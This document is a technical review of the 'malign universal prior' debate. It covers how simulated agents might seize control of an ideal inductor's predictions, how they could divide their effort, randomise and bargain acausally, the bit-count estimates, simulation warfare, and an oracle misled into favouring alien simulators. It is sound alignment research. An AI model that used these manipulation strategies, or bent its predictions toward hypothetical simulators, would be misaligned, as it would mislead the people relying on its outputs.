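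The agents should therefore favour one inductor only if their influence is weak even at their best target. Suppose the odds are 1,000 at one inductor and 0.05 at another. The agents should give about 85 per cent of their effort to the second, although even full effort there would give them less than 5 per cent of its prediction. Moving that effort from the first inductor loses them about 0.6 percentage points of control there and gains them about 4 at the second. With two equally important inductors, the agents should never ignore one where full effort would give them more than a fifth of the prediction.

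Christiano's agents instead weight each target by its importance and by the weight their own world has in that user's prior. If the odds of 1,000 and 500 differ only because of language, this rule gives two thirds of the effort to the easier target, when the best division would give it less than half. The agents lose under 0.2 percentage points of total control as a result. When the odds are 0.1 and 0.05, the rule gives them 7.9 points, compared with 9.1 under the best division. Christiano's rule suits the log score, which keeps rising with a sequence's probability, in proportion to the sequence's importance, whereas control of a prediction levels off near 100 per cent.

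The model also assumes that half the control is worth half as much. But some users might act on whichever outcome has a probability above one half. Agents with odds of 0.1 would gain nothing from such users, however they divided their effort. Agents with odds of 1,000 could decide the choices of up to 999 of them, because they would need only slightly better than even odds for each.

### How many predictors the agents can reach

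If there are $n$ equally important inductors with the same odds $k$, the agents do best to treat them all alike. Their control, added up over all the inductors, comes to

$$\frac{nk}{n+k}.$$

With odds of 1,000, agents who spread their effort across ten inductors control 99 per cent of each prediction. They control half of each prediction if they spread it across a thousand inductors, and only 0.1 per cent if they spread it across a million. Their total control keeps rising as they add inductors, but it never exceeds the equivalent of full control over 1,000 of them.

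Cohen expected agents with very little influence to concentrate on a few worlds, in which case ours probably wouldn't be among them. Suppose they shorten their list of targets until choosing from it takes 7 bits fewer than singling out our camera. Our camera then has about a 99 per cent chance of not being on the list. Civilisations might choose different lists, so that about 1 per cent of them include us, but picking out those civilisations adds the 7 bits back. Concentration therefore makes the weight that each civilisation aims at us more uncertain, but doesn't change the average across civilisations.

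Christiano replied by comparing the agents' programs with the direct program that samples from the important predictions. If the agents' programs have more weight, the agents can sample from the same list and control every important prediction. If they have less, the agents might still take over a few predictions by concentrating on them. Christiano agreed that this wouldn't matter, because those predictions would be a tiny fraction unless the two weights were very close. Cohen thought this analysis was about right.

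To see where the tiny fraction comes from, suppose the direct program has 100 times the agents' weight and spreads it evenly over 1,000 predictions. Agents who put all their weight on one of these predictions would have odds of 10 to 1 in their favour. If they instead spread it evenly over ten, they would have even odds on each, but ten is only 1 per cent of the list. Spreading hurts the agents' odds against the intended model for a particular camera, which puts all its weight on that camera's data, but not against a program that spreads its weight in the same way.

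Some readers of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* thought the whole argument depended on numbers of this kind. Veedrac objected in the comments that a limited number of small worlds would be trying to manipulate far more worlds than they have room for. In Veedrac's view, even if most inductors had a would-be manipulator somewhere, most would escape manipulation, and agents who coordinated might still reach only a very small fraction. A later reviewer compares the problem to counting pigeons and holes, and asks how many civilisations there are among programs up to one length and how many users of the prior there are among programs up to another. The reviewer calls these the central questions and would welcome even rough estimates.

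In the model, a shortage of weight protects the typical user when there are many more than $k$ users. It doesn't protect a user whose decision has a large share of the total importance, because the agents would still target that user.

Another reader asked how agents could choose which user to target, since many users might have the same simple civilisation among their hypotheses and each would require a different manipulation. Xu replied that they can choose at random, because a hundredth of the resources is better than nothing. This works for agents with a large lead. Choosing at random among a hundred users reduces that lead by about 7 bits, so agents who were 10 bits ahead would still have odds of about 10 to 1 in their favour for each user.

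### Acting only some of the time

The agents could also spend their effort on their own world, so Christiano suggested that they might attempt manipulation with only a small probability. Cohen's comparison with buying shoes was one of several objections to this suggestion.

Cohen also thought Christiano had an unusual and mistaken model of how agents behave. Christiano seemed to assume that if something makes up 1 per cent of what agents value, they will flip six or seven coins and, with 1 per cent probability, behave as if they valued nothing else. Cohen couldn't see how tossing a coin to choose between two policies could produce more value than either policy alone.

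Choosing between two options by coin toss normally can't do better than picking the better one, because the value of the toss is the average of its two results. Christiano answered that manipulation is an exception. The user's beliefs about the agents' programs depend linearly on the agents' probability of acting, but the prediction is a ratio of weights, so the agents' reward isn't linear in that probability.

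Agents can sometimes do better by randomising than by either certainly acting or certainly not acting. Suppose that full-scale manipulation would use resources worth twice as much to the agents as complete control of the prediction, and that their odds are 1,000 to 1 if they are certain to act. Acting would then lose them about as much as complete control is worth, and not acting would gain them nothing. If they act with a probability of 2 per cent, their odds are still 20 to 1, so they control 95 per cent of the prediction, while the resources they use are worth on average only 4 per cent as much as complete control. Their net gain is about 91 per cent of the value of complete control. Cohen's buyer wouldn't benefit from randomising in this way, because half a chance of shoes is worth only half as much as the shoes.

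The example depends on the user taking account of the agents' policy without knowing how the coin landed. If the user does this, the agents don't need the odd psychology Cohen described, because they randomise only when it benefits them. With odds of 0.1, randomising would benefit them far less, because halving the probability of acting would cut their control from 9.1 to 4.8 per cent, which is nearly as bad a trade as the shoes.

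Christiano said that if the agents are $X$ bits ahead, anyone who expects the intended model to dominate has to argue that the agents wouldn't act even with a probability of $2^{-X}$. For a 20-bit lead, that probability is about one in a million, and acting with it would leave the agents with half the prediction.

Randomising doesn't help agents choose a channel for a particular string, because there the weights add up. Christiano's original essay suggested that if two channels conflict, the agents could use each with a probability proportional to its weight. If the channels have weights of 3 and 1, this gives the agents an average weight of 2.5, compared with 3 if they always use the heavier one. Christiano later granted that a civilisation with a very good grasp of its situation would do better to focus on the best set of channels, though he still saw randomising as a way to save resources.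 Strong agents should therefore focus on the best channels while spreading their effort over many targets.

### Rivals who want different predictions

So far the agents have faced only the intended model. If rival civilisations also have $R_i$ times the intended model's weight at inductor $i$, the agents control

$$\frac{k_i r_i}{1+R_i+k_i r_i}$$

of its prediction, just as if there were no rivals and their odds were $k_i/(1+R_i)$. Agents with odds of 1,000 who face rivals with odds of 10,000 are in the position of agents with odds of 0.1. They may do best to concentrate again, on whichever inductor their rivals have neglected. The agents in Christiano's story similarly consider what other civilisations will be trying to influence before they decide where to act.

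Opposing civilisations might cancel each other out, though Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the simplest one may dominate. A civilisation whose world takes 10 more bits to describe has only about a thousandth of the weight, so opposing civilisations must be within a few bits of each other to roughly cancel out.

Agents who took over a world through its inductor could also use that world to influence further inductors, so one success might lead to others. Xu thought this effect might be quite strong, or might amount to nothing because weight falls so steeply with complexity that an extra world adds little.

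Even if two opposing camps had equal weight and their influence cancelled out, the user's prediction would still be distorted. Suppose the intended model correctly predicts a 1, and each camp has 1,000 times its weight. If one camp writes a 1 and the other a 0, the inductor gives a 1 a probability of just over one half, and the user loses almost everything the intended model could contribute. If the camps' weights were split 60 to 40, the inductor would give the heavier camp's bit a probability of about 60%, whether or not that bit was correct.

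*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a comment in which Wei Dai imagines many simulators who push events in different directions. He says people who might be in their simulations would be highly motivated to work out how the pushes are distributed rather than assume they cancel. In an example from the forum essay *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, humans ask an oracle whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its demands. The oracle reasons that the aliens' values are probably more common across the multiverse than humanity's, so the most likely manipulators are on the aliens' side.

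How well Xu's 1 per cent strategy works for a hundred evenly matched rivals depends on how the coin tosses affect the prior. Suppose each civilisation makes a separate draw for every decision, using a calculation whose result is determined by its own physics. An ideal inductor's prior would then reflect the result. No civilisation would act on about 37 per cent of decisions, exactly one would act on another 37 per cent, and two or more would act on the remaining 26 per cent. Each civilisation would be the only one acting on about 0.37 per cent of decisions.

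If the user knows only the probabilities, however, all hundred civilisations count at a hundredth of their full weight and are as evenly matched as before. They save resources but don't end the conflict. They would do better with a shared rule that assigned each decision to exactly one of them, but they would have to settle on the same rule.

They would also have to follow it. If the other 99 act only 1 per cent of the time, a civilisation that always acts gets far more than its share. Xu expects the civilisations not to cheat in this way, for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory. If all those that reason alike cheat, they are competing again. This reason not to cheat applies only to civilisations that reason similarly enough.

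Conflict might also break out inside a single world. One of Xu's readers predicted an "intergalactic war over what string to output", arguing that intelligent beings' values are mainly directed against those of their neighbours. Xu replied that the exponential fall in weight and trade between worlds make such a war unlikely. The fall in weight is a good answer for rivals in different worlds. Factions in the same world share its description, so neither has an advantage from simplicity, though they can meet and negotiate directly.

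### Bargains between worlds

In Christiano's story, if the agents conclude that they are far ahead of the intended model, their main competitors are other agents. In that case, he thinks it reasonably likely that they would strike bargains early in their history to avoid wasting resources. They would then use only enough resources to make sure that agents collectively dominate the prediction.

Civilisations that care about different things have something to trade. Suppose two civilisations each have odds of 1,000 at two inductors, A and B. The first values control of A at 3 and control of B at 1, while the second values A at 1 and B at 3. If they compete, each does best to put about three quarters of its effort into its favourite, and each gets a value of roughly 2.5. If each leaves the other's favourite alone, both get about 3.

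But strong agents lose almost nothing by breaking this bargain. A civilisation that secretly moved half its effort to the other's inductor would still control 99.8 per cent of its own and would also take about a third of the other's. It would get 3.3, while its partner would fall to about 2. Civilisations in separate worlds have no court to enforce the agreement, and they can't observe whether the others are keeping it.

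The civilisations can't communicate with each other, but Xu's "more exotic" proposal is acausal trade, in which each party works out that the other exists and what it wants, then does its part because it expects a party that reasons similarly to do the same. Civilisations could form collectives this way and push predictions in an agreed direction. Xu warns that this "leads to much weirdness". It also requires each civilisation to guess the others' values fairly well.

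If such trade works, it changes which targets an individual civilisation should choose. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the idea that agents can benefit distant agents who reason like them by treating their own choice as evidence of what the others will do. A contributor to the forum discussion of *acausal normalcy* thinks this idea implies a single best compromise morality, and that anyone who departs from that morality gives up gains from trade. On this view, people should act mostly on the values and resources they expect to exist across the universe, and look for values that their own position makes them unusually able to serve.

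Simulated agents who reasoned like this could divide inductors among themselves by language. Suppose a civilisation has odds of 1,000 at an inductor that uses language $U$ and odds of 10 at an equally important one that uses $V$. Acting alone, it should give about 90 per cent of its effort to the inductor that uses $V$, where it is weaker. But if a partner has the opposite strengths, each can focus on the inductor whose language makes its own world simple. Cooperation therefore gives strong agents a good reason to favour one predictor, which they lack when they act alone.

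This agreement is unlikely to benefit the user. The two camps, each with 1,000 times the intended model's weight, had cancelled each other out, but together they would put 2,000 times its weight behind a single answer. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* suggests that this answer might be to hand power to an AI that estimates the distribution of all possible simulators' values and serves it, since they have a common interest in persuading the user to do so.

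Vanessa Kosoy notes in the discussion under Xu's essay that the manipulation is structured like acausal bargaining between the manipulator and the predictor. She thinks decision theories that block such bargaining might also rule out the manipulation. But a user who adopted one of these theories wouldn't stop the civilisations from bargaining among themselves, since that depends on the civilisations' own decision theories.

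## Adding up the bits

How widely simulated agents should spread their effort depends on how much weight they start with. Christiano, Xu, Steiner and Cohen have all estimated this weight, but they count different items and compare the agents with different alternatives.

### From tens of bits to thousands

In his 2016 essay, Christiano gives the agents the most weight. He finds it plausible that, leaving aside programs that print nothing interesting, the agents' share of the prior exceeds one in a million or one in a billion, a penalty of less than 20 or 30 bits. He expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can describe worlds where life can arise, and that a rule for reading bits out of such a world needs only a little more. His figure leaves out the agents' choice of a sequence to imitate.

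The number of states matters a great deal. The rule table of a Turing machine with one tape, two symbols and $n$ states has $2n$ entries, and each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state. That makes $4n$ options per entry, so writing out the table takes

$$2n\,\log_2(4n)$$

bits. This is 12 bits for two states, 32 for four, and about 284 for the 22 states in Christiano's later story about humanity's future. He chose 22 to make the story vivid, not as an estimate. But if life needed a machine with a table that long, the agents' share would be nowhere near one in a billion.

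*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the Game of Life as a rough lower bound. Xu allows 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that samples one cell at long intervals. That makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he widens the estimate to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Even 10 bytes is 80 bits, while Christiano's one in a billion is about 30.

Half of the 128 bits specify the starting pattern, one for each cell in an 8-by-8 block. Xu guesses that a block of this size has room for a pattern that leads to intelligent life. He notes that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever, and that one of 12 cells copies itself in a variant of the game called HighLife. But the agents' weight comes from every pattern that would work, so fewer than 64 bits may be needed. If one pattern in 1,000 eventually led to life, about 10 bits would be enough, though nobody knows the actual fraction.

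Xu compares these figures with the information in the user's data. By the time somebody uses the prior to make an important decision, the data show that they are using it, that the decision matters and which universal machine they chose. He estimates this information at a megabyte or more and infers that every program that still fits the data is at least a million bytes long. The agents' world would take up at most 1,000 of those bytes, leaving the rest for details that make its inhabitants more likely to target this decision. He acknowledges "some cart-horse issues" with this argument.

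The two figures aren't comparable, because a million bytes of data don't require a million-byte program. A short program can print a million digits of pi, for example. The bits needed to encode any noise in the data cancel out of the odds. Any bytes that make the agents more willing to act reduce their weight like any other bytes, so a long record doesn't let them add such bytes without losing weight.

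It is better to compare the agents' 10 to 1,000 bytes with the number of bits needed to point to the camera. In the comments on Steiner's essay, one reader puts the observable universe at about $10^{185}$ Planck volumes, a unit far smaller than an atom, and its age at about $10^{62}$ of the corresponding units of time. Singling out one such volume at one such moment takes about 820 bits, or roughly 100 bytes. Singling out a cubic centimetre and a second takes about 350 bits. The rule that turns the camera's state into bits would add to either figure. Both figures are well inside Xu's range for the agents, so we can't tell from his count which of the two takes fewer bits.

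### Picking out one observer

Like Veedrac, Steiner at first thought there were too few simple worlds to manipulate all the complicated ones. In 2022 he tried to estimate the numbers and changed his mind.

He asked what program would print everything one observer has experienced. At 10 million bits per second for 80 years, those experiences come to about $10^{16}$ bits. Simulating the whole universe and then picking out the observer takes fewer bits than describing the Earth directly. Listing the states of the Earth's $10^{51}$ electrons would take far more bits than the experiences themselves.

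Let $w$ be the cost of our universe and $a$ the cost of the observer's architecture, including a rule for reading its memories. If $N$ observers share that architecture, the intended model needs $w + a + \log_2 N$ bits. The agents need $w'$ bits for their own universe and $r$ for the rule that reads their message. They also need $w$ to select our universe and $\log_2 n$ to select one of the $n$ observers here who use an ideal inductor. Since $w$ appears on both sides, the agents' route is shorter when

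$$a + \log_2\frac{N}{n} > w' + r.$$

Steiner guesses that a universe might take only a few hundred bits to specify. A simple computer's architecture might take up to a few thousand, and a human's about $10^8$, judging by functional DNA. He expects $\log_2 N$ to be very large, because quantum events can turn out in many ways and each outcome gives a slightly different observer. A person who listened to a Geiger counter for a few years would take in about $10^8$ unpredictable bits.

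He treats the two reading rules as roughly equal, so the result depends on the number of users. If only one observer in the universe ever consults an ideal inductor, the agents win easily. If every similar observer does, $n$ equals $N$ and the agents lose by the number of bits needed to specify their own universe. But they can still use few bits to pick out an unusual user, such as the first person to consult an inductor on a decision that will affect the rest of the universe.

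Steiner's own figures are a reason to doubt that the reading rules are equal. The agents find users by searching, so their program doesn't have to describe anyone's architecture. If that architecture takes 2,000 bits to describe, the agents' reading rule takes 100 and each universe takes 300, the agents have a 1,600-bit advantage even when everybody uses an inductor.

His count of users may be too low, which would unfairly disadvantage the intended model. If $N$ includes observers in every quantum branch, meaning every complete set of outcomes, $n$ should include the users in every branch too. Suppose each branch has 10 billion similar observers and one user. The rarity of users then gives the agents an advantage of only 33 bits, which wouldn't offset the 300 bits needed to specify a universe if the reading rules really were equal.

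One commenter doubted that $w'$ could be small, because the agents' universe needs enough computing power to simulate ours. Steiner replied that a short program can run every possible program by advancing a growing list of them one step at a time. The commenter still worried that the agents must finish their calculations before the first point in their world that a short rule would read. A very late but easily described starting time might solve this.

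Steiner was about 85 per cent confident in his conclusion, but he thought a clever way of writing the laws of physics around the observer might reverse it. He regards the result as mostly a curiosity because nobody has an ideal inductor.

### Cohen's table

Cohen breaks the agents' route into five items and compares it with the direct program. He gives each item a point estimate and a range, and he is 50 per cent confident that his estimate would still be within the range after an hour's thought.

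| Item | Point estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet printed anything | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate the important sequences | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 | |
| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

The direct program is 66 bits shorter, which gives it odds of about $7 \times 10^{19}$ to 1. When Cohen lowered his estimate for the channel to 25 bits, with a range of 15 to 60, the agents' total fell to 81 bits, the gap to 51 bits, and the odds to about $2 \times 10^{15}$ to 1.

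Cohen left out the bits needed to get past trivial programs, such as one that prints endless zeros, because he would add the same number to both routes. Both routes also have to include the choice of our camera from the list of important sequences, and he left that out too. The 66 bits are therefore the direct program's lead over the agents, not the intended model's.

The two decisions in the table add 20 bits together, so Cohen is assuming that about one in a million civilisations would make both. Christiano found this surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible", and said it depended on how many resources the influence took. He would combine the two decisions, because agents who want influence would first imitate the sequences and then deviate, but this removes at most 5 bits. Another 18 would go if we dropped the bits counted for a program that hasn't started printing, which Christiano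 thinks the agents can avoid by using channels that start late. Even with both changes, the agents would need 58 bits, compared with 30 for the direct program.

### How short the direct program could be

The direct program imitates the same sequences as the agents but contains no agents who want to distort them. If the direct program is much shorter, the user still gets the accurate predictions that the agents would have made to gain weight, and a later false prediction from the agents barely changes the overall prediction. With Cohen's revised figures, the agents would control about 4 parts in $10^{16}$ of that prediction.

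Cohen thinks the disagreement is over which of two descriptions of these sequences is shorter. The first is "the universal prior, restricted to strings that matter to decision-makers". The second is "something that agents sometimes print", which must include bits to specify which times "sometimes" refers to. He expects the first to be short because Christiano explained it briefly in words.

Christiano replied that the direct program has to specify the prior within itself, which normally takes far more bits than specifying a world with agents. The program needs an interpreter for the inductor's language, and even a simple interpreter is much longer than the simplest universes written in that language. Cohen answered that the agents face this overhead too, since advanced life needs a world that can support general computation. He expects worlds that organise themselves into simple computations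 to be at least as common as worlds that organise themselves into life, and he counts the direct program as a simple computation.

This answer seems incomplete. A world that can support any computation doesn't single out this one. The program that runs all programs will eventually run the direct program, but to print only that program's output it needs a pointer, which would normally take about as many bits as the direct program. Agents supply the pointer by wanting to do the calculation, and Cohen's table already counts the bits for this. But a machine that can return its own specification would avoid much of the overhead that Christiano has in mind.

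The direct program would still have to define an important prediction. In the discussion under Mikulik's essay, Christiano asked a critic how many bits it would take to say that the predictions people make about a string with the universal prior are very important. He thought spelling out a particular prior would take too many bits, because there are too many languages to choose from, so the program would have to refer to whichever prior the people in that world were using.

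He considered it fairly unlikely that this would be cheaper than the agents' alternative, which is to specify some arbitrary feature of a rich world that life can control. If the agents actually control a fraction $g$ of such features, this adds

$$\log_2\frac{1}{g}$$

bits. For example, if it takes 15 bits to specify a feature and the agents control one in 1,000, they need about 25 bits. Christiano admitted that a definition of importance might turn out to be shorter, and said that "the entire game is in the constants". The critic didn't offer a number.

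Christiano's proposal to scan many worlds for a beacon rests on a related argument. He expects that for any program that looks for important predictors, there is a shorter one that looks for signals built by agents. Agents can build whichever signal is easiest to specify, whereas nobody designs an important decision to be easy to recognise. Scanning for signals would replace the first three items in Cohen's table. It would also avoid most of the bits needed to specify the decision to imitate the important sequences, because such signals would seldom exist unless somebody had built them for this purpose.

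Cohen thought the two scans were very similar, since the worlds with important predictions are probably the worlds with agents. He first guessed that their lengths were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He also warned that a narrower search doesn't always need a longer program. A program that finds prime numbers is probably shorter than one that finds numbers with fewer than six factors, even though every prime has fewer than six.

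Christiano has a good reason to expect the scan for signals to be shorter, but it doesn't show how much shorter. In another exchange, he suggested that the intended model might be something like "find the important strings that someone is trying to predict with the universal prior". That model would need a very short definition of importance to compete, while the agents could use the best definition they could think of without lengthening their program.

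### Which entries decide the result

The next table starts from Cohen's revised figures and changes one assumption at a time, except in the row that lowers all the agents' items together. The last two rows show the result if a scan for signals is 8 to 15 bits shorter than the direct program.

| Change | Agents' total | Direct program | Shorter route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 30 | Direct program, by 51 |
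| Channel at the bottom of its range | 71 | 30 | Direct program, by 41 |
| All five of the agents' items at the bottom of their ranges | 44 | 30 | Direct program, by 14 |
| Direct program at the top of its range | 81 | 100 | Agents, by 19 |
| Scan for signals, with both decisions charged | 35–42 | 30 | Direct program, by 5–12 |
| Scan for signals, with the decision to imitate free | 20–27 | 30 | Agents, by 3–10 |

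Within Cohen's ranges, the length of the direct program is the only item that can reverse the result on its own. The agents' route becomes shorter once the direct program exceeds 81 bits. But Cohen said his ranges were fairly correlated, so whatever makes the direct program longer might make the agents' route longer too. If every item were at the top of its range, the agents would need 187 bits and the direct program would still be 87 bits shorter.

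In the rows that include a scan for signals, even a moderate penalty of 15 bits for deciding to imitate the important sequences is enough to change the winner. Christiano called the quantitative comparison a blow-out in the agents' favour, and said his main uncertainty was whether any sophisticated civilisation would want to do this.

Without the direct program, Cohen's figures imply that the intended model would need far more bits than the agents. Suppose our world contains a million equally important predictions. The agents need 20 bits to choose one, for a total of 101. The intended model needs about 350 bits just to specify a cubic centimetre and a second. The bits needed to specify our world are the same for both and cancel, so the agents need about 250 fewer bits. But if some clever rule could find the camera in 60 bits, the intended model would need 41 fewer bits than the agents. The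 user's protection therefore depends on a short direct program or a way to find the camera in far fewer bits.

None of these totals accounts for the possibility that the agents fail to understand the people who use the prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* doubts that agents in a computable world could work out what those people will do with an uncomputable prior. If they can't, a short program doesn't help them. The direct program would have the same difficulty, because it is also computable and has to find the same users. The intended model would then win, because it doesn't have to find anyone who uses the prior.

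Steiner had suggested a partial solution. The agents can simulate our world until somebody first consults an ideal inductor, and so learn what data it has received. To go further, they can follow every possible answer, which takes one extra bit for each bit of the answer. No computable program can predict those answers in general, so he thinks rival programs would need the same number of extra bits.

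This lets the agents match the data, but they also have to judge which answer would serve their goals. If finding suitable users also takes judgement, rather than exhaustive simulation, the direct program gets longer because it has to include code for that judgement. The agents develop judgement as their world runs, which adds no bits.

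## When the predictor itself may be in a simulation

Anyone who runs an inductor knows that its data reach an inductor, but a standard inductor doesn't take this into account. It weighs programs only by length, so a program that reads a camera wired to an inductor gets no more weight than an equally long one that reads a random dust cloud. Simulated agents get much of their advantage from taking into account where the data go. They plan for the case in which someone feeds their output to an inductor before an important decision, and they ignore every other possible source of data.

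### Giving the inductor the agents' update

Cole Wyeth considers this gap a mistake in the universal prior. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he argues that whatever makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but Solomonoff induction would assign a low probability to "running inside of a robot". He had previously thought that if a sound method of induction gave weight to the possibility of simulators, people should too, in which case nobody was really attacking the method. The gap persuaded him that Solomonoff induction might give that possibility more weight than we should.

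*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests closing the gap with a naturalised form of Solomonoff induction, which would itself make the anthropic update. Naturalised induction is the unsolved problem of designing a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it reasons about. The forum reference page *naturalized induction* contrasts this with "Cartesian" reasoning, which assumes a strict boundary between the reasoner and its environment. Solomonoff induction is the standard example of Cartesian reasoning. One open subproblem the page lists is how a reasoner should condition on its own existence.

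The update could save the intended model hundreds of bits. In the earlier example with a million equally important predictions, the agents needed 101 bits by Cohen's revised figures, and the intended model needed about 350. Both totals exclude the bits for our world, which are the same for each. If the inductor could assume that its data feed an important prediction, the intended model would need only 20 bits to find the camera among the million. The agents would then need 81 more bits than the intended model, instead of about 250 fewer.

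A commenter on the 2017 post proposes providing the update indirectly, by letting hypotheses refer to the inductor's own source code using almost no bits. The intended model can then use the short instruction "find a place where this code is running" instead of directions to one particular camera. But the instruction matches every place where the code runs, and the user can't control who else runs it.

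### Filling the world with inductors

Suppose that alien civilisations, which may share our universe, spend some of their resources guessing what data $x$ humans will give to an inductor. For each guess, they build their own naturalised inductors and feed them $x$. They then add bits, such as a manipulative message, that would help the aliens take over the humans' system if the humans' inductor predicted them. A naturalised inductor that has received $x$ has to estimate which of the world's inductors it is. If most of the inductors with the same history belong to aliens, it will predict the aliens' bits.

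The 2017 post calls this simulation warfare. These aliens rely on building many inductors, rather than on having a short program as Christiano's agents do. Their world needn't be simpler than ours, and they don't need an output channel that a short rule would pick out, because a naturalised inductor takes account of inductors wherever they are. But they have to guess the data. If they built 999 billion inductors and one in a billion received exactly our data, 999 of them would share our inductor's history.

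Perhaps the inductor could recognise simulations and leave them out of the count. Aliens could then use real planets instead, setting aside some of the many galaxies for "zoos", planets that resemble those where life evolves naturally. In the post's example of predicting what a person in a sealed room will write, aliens could send nanobots into each zoo to influence the writing. The planet, the person and the sensor would all be real, but aliens would have chosen what came next on most of the Earths where an inductor had received this data.

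Wei Dai applies a similar idea to the ordinary universal prior, in a comment that Wyeth quotes. He imagines another world with the same laws of physics $P$ as ours but different starting conditions. A civilisation there makes a trillion full-scale reconstructions of our world, each with hidden nanobots. If $s$ is a world's starting conditions and $t$ is the location of the predictor, specifying the predictor takes

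$$K(P) + K(s \mid P) + K(t \mid P, s)$$

bits, whether $s$ and $t$ describe our world or a reconstruction in the other one. The nanobots add nothing, because the civilisation that builds them develops from $s$ under the ordinary laws. If each reconstruction is about as easy to specify as the original, together they have a trillion times its weight. Dai's argument assumes that a civilisation at our world's stage is fairly likely to go on to do this. Some won't, but he expects the number of copies that each builder can make to more than compensate. With a trillion copies each, the reconstructions would be ahead by a million to one even if only one civilisation in a million built them.

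Making more copies helps less if some places are easier to describe than others. The weights of all the places in a world can't add up to more than the world's weight. For example, $2^{40}$ copies (about a trillion) at places that take 100 bits each together get $2^{-60}$ of their world's weight, while one copy at a place that takes 10 bits gets $2^{-10}$. Wyeth makes a similar point in reply to another commenter, who had assumed that a trillion simulations would count a trillion times as much as one. Under a universal prior, a civilisation would do better to build one copy in an easily described place than many in places that are hard to describe. The number of copies matters more if the predictor is a naturalised inductor that counts every copy equally.

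Experience might eventually settle the matter, since each uneventful day is evidence against the hypothesis that somebody is about to intervene. Dai replies that simulators can stop a simulation some time after intervening and reuse the computer for a new one, which starts from an untouched copy of the world's latest state. There would then always be simulations that have looked ordinary so far. Wyeth thinks the predictor would still learn eventually. He expects interventions to follow pivotal moments, which he thinks have short descriptions. The number of short descriptions is limited, so pivotal moments must become rarer, and the hypothesis that someone intervenes after them loses weight as they pass without incident. He admits that this could take many years, during which the possibility of intervention might influence important decisions.

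### Weighting inductors by what they affect

A natural Earth can influence much more of the universe than a zoo. The 2017 post therefore considers a naturalised inductor that gives more weight to inductors whose decisions affect more of the universe. The agents already weight their targets by importance, and this would build a similar weighting into the predictor.

An invented example shows how much this could change the answer. Suppose 999 simulated inductors and one real one have all received the same data. If we count them equally, the probability that a given one is simulated is 99.9 per cent. Now suppose that the real inductor's decision matters a million times more than each simulated one's. The real case's share of the total importance is

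$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000 + 999} \approx 99.9\%.$$

Aliens could still outweigh the real case by running enough simulations. A million simulations would reduce the real case's share to one half, and a billion to 0.1 per cent.

The aliens could also exploit a mistake in the measure of importance. The designer has to decide what matters before the inductor has learned anything about the universe. The post notes that inductors near regions of space that are more habitable for humans should count for more. Suppose the designer instead measures influence by volume of space, and aliens give each of the 999 copies control of a large region that is useless to everyone. If each region scores a hundredth as much as everything the real Earth can affect, the real case's share falls from 99.9 per cent to about 9 per cent. The post compares this to trading with distant civilisations before knowing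 which resources one values. Its author was pessimistic about finding a measure that aliens couldn't exploit, and reports that Christiano was too.

One commenter replies that nobody has to define importance by hand. Suppose aliens have probably made copies of a person, and the copies will see something strange in the next hour. The person is right to think they may be about to see it. But if the original on Earth has far more influence than the copies, the person should act as though they were the original. An agent that chooses actions by their consequences will do this automatically, provided it has the right utility function (the measure of how good each outcome is).

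In the example, suppose the inductor is asked about a plan that would succeed in the real case but that the simulators will cause to fail in all 999 simulations. It correctly reports a 99.9 per cent chance that the next thing it sees will be failure. If success in the real case is worth 1,000,000 units and avoiding failure in a simulation is worth 1, going ahead has an expected value of

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

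units, while holding back is worth about 1. The plan is therefore worth pursuing even though it will almost certainly appear to fail. The user can't work this out from the reported 99.9 per cent, because it doesn't show how much of the predicted failure comes from simulations. An agent with the right utility function can, if it has access to the separate hypotheses.

The agent still needs a way to get its utility function. The commenter thinks it could plausibly acquire one through something like inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person values from their behaviour. But the commenter points out that the machine would rely on its predictor to work out what the person would do in situations it hasn't observed, so aliens who can distort those predictions can also distort the values it learns. An agent with distorted values would then misjudge which cases matter.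 The post's author agrees that learning values only moves the problem to another level.

The commenter also suggests a way to limit the damage. The false hypotheses must agree with the true one nearly all the time, because they lose weight whenever the person does something they didn't predict. They will probably diverge only at late times, so a long period of passive observation isn't enough to eliminate them. But the machine can detect where its hypotheses disagree, so it could learn the person's goals while giving very little weight to those times. This might reveal what the person is trying to achieve in the period when the predictions agree, though not what they ultimately value. The method works only if the true hypothesis still has substantial weight. If the false ones are 80 bits ahead, the inductor will give their predictions nearly all the probability, and the machine will hardly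 detect the disagreement.

### Whether the universal prior is needed

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. In his story, humans deciding whether to fight aliens or give in ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president, looking back in ten years, will approve of the choice. The oracle honestly tries to predict what observers will see. It reasons that someone could use few resources to run millions of short simulations containing only an oracle and its observations at a pivotal moment like this one. It concludes that it is probably in one of these simulations, and that whoever runs the simulation controls what it sees next. The simulators can show a disapproving president if the humans fight and an approving one if they give in. The oracle predicts accordingly, and if it is in the real world,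 its makers act on a prediction that fits only the simulations.

Matolcsi sees two errors here. The first is overlooking that the oracle and the humans may have good reason to disagree about whether they are in a simulation. When the humans hand over a border planet to the aliens, a farmer there objects that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to mislead an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but thinks he probably doesn't exist beyond the one sentence it has heard. The second error, which Matolcsi considers more serious, is that the humans asked for a probability when they should have cared about expected value. Even an oracle that takes the farmer's existence for granted might conclude that someone is simulating the whole of Earth, because the simulation would still take few resources relative to the value of influencing a universe's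 future.

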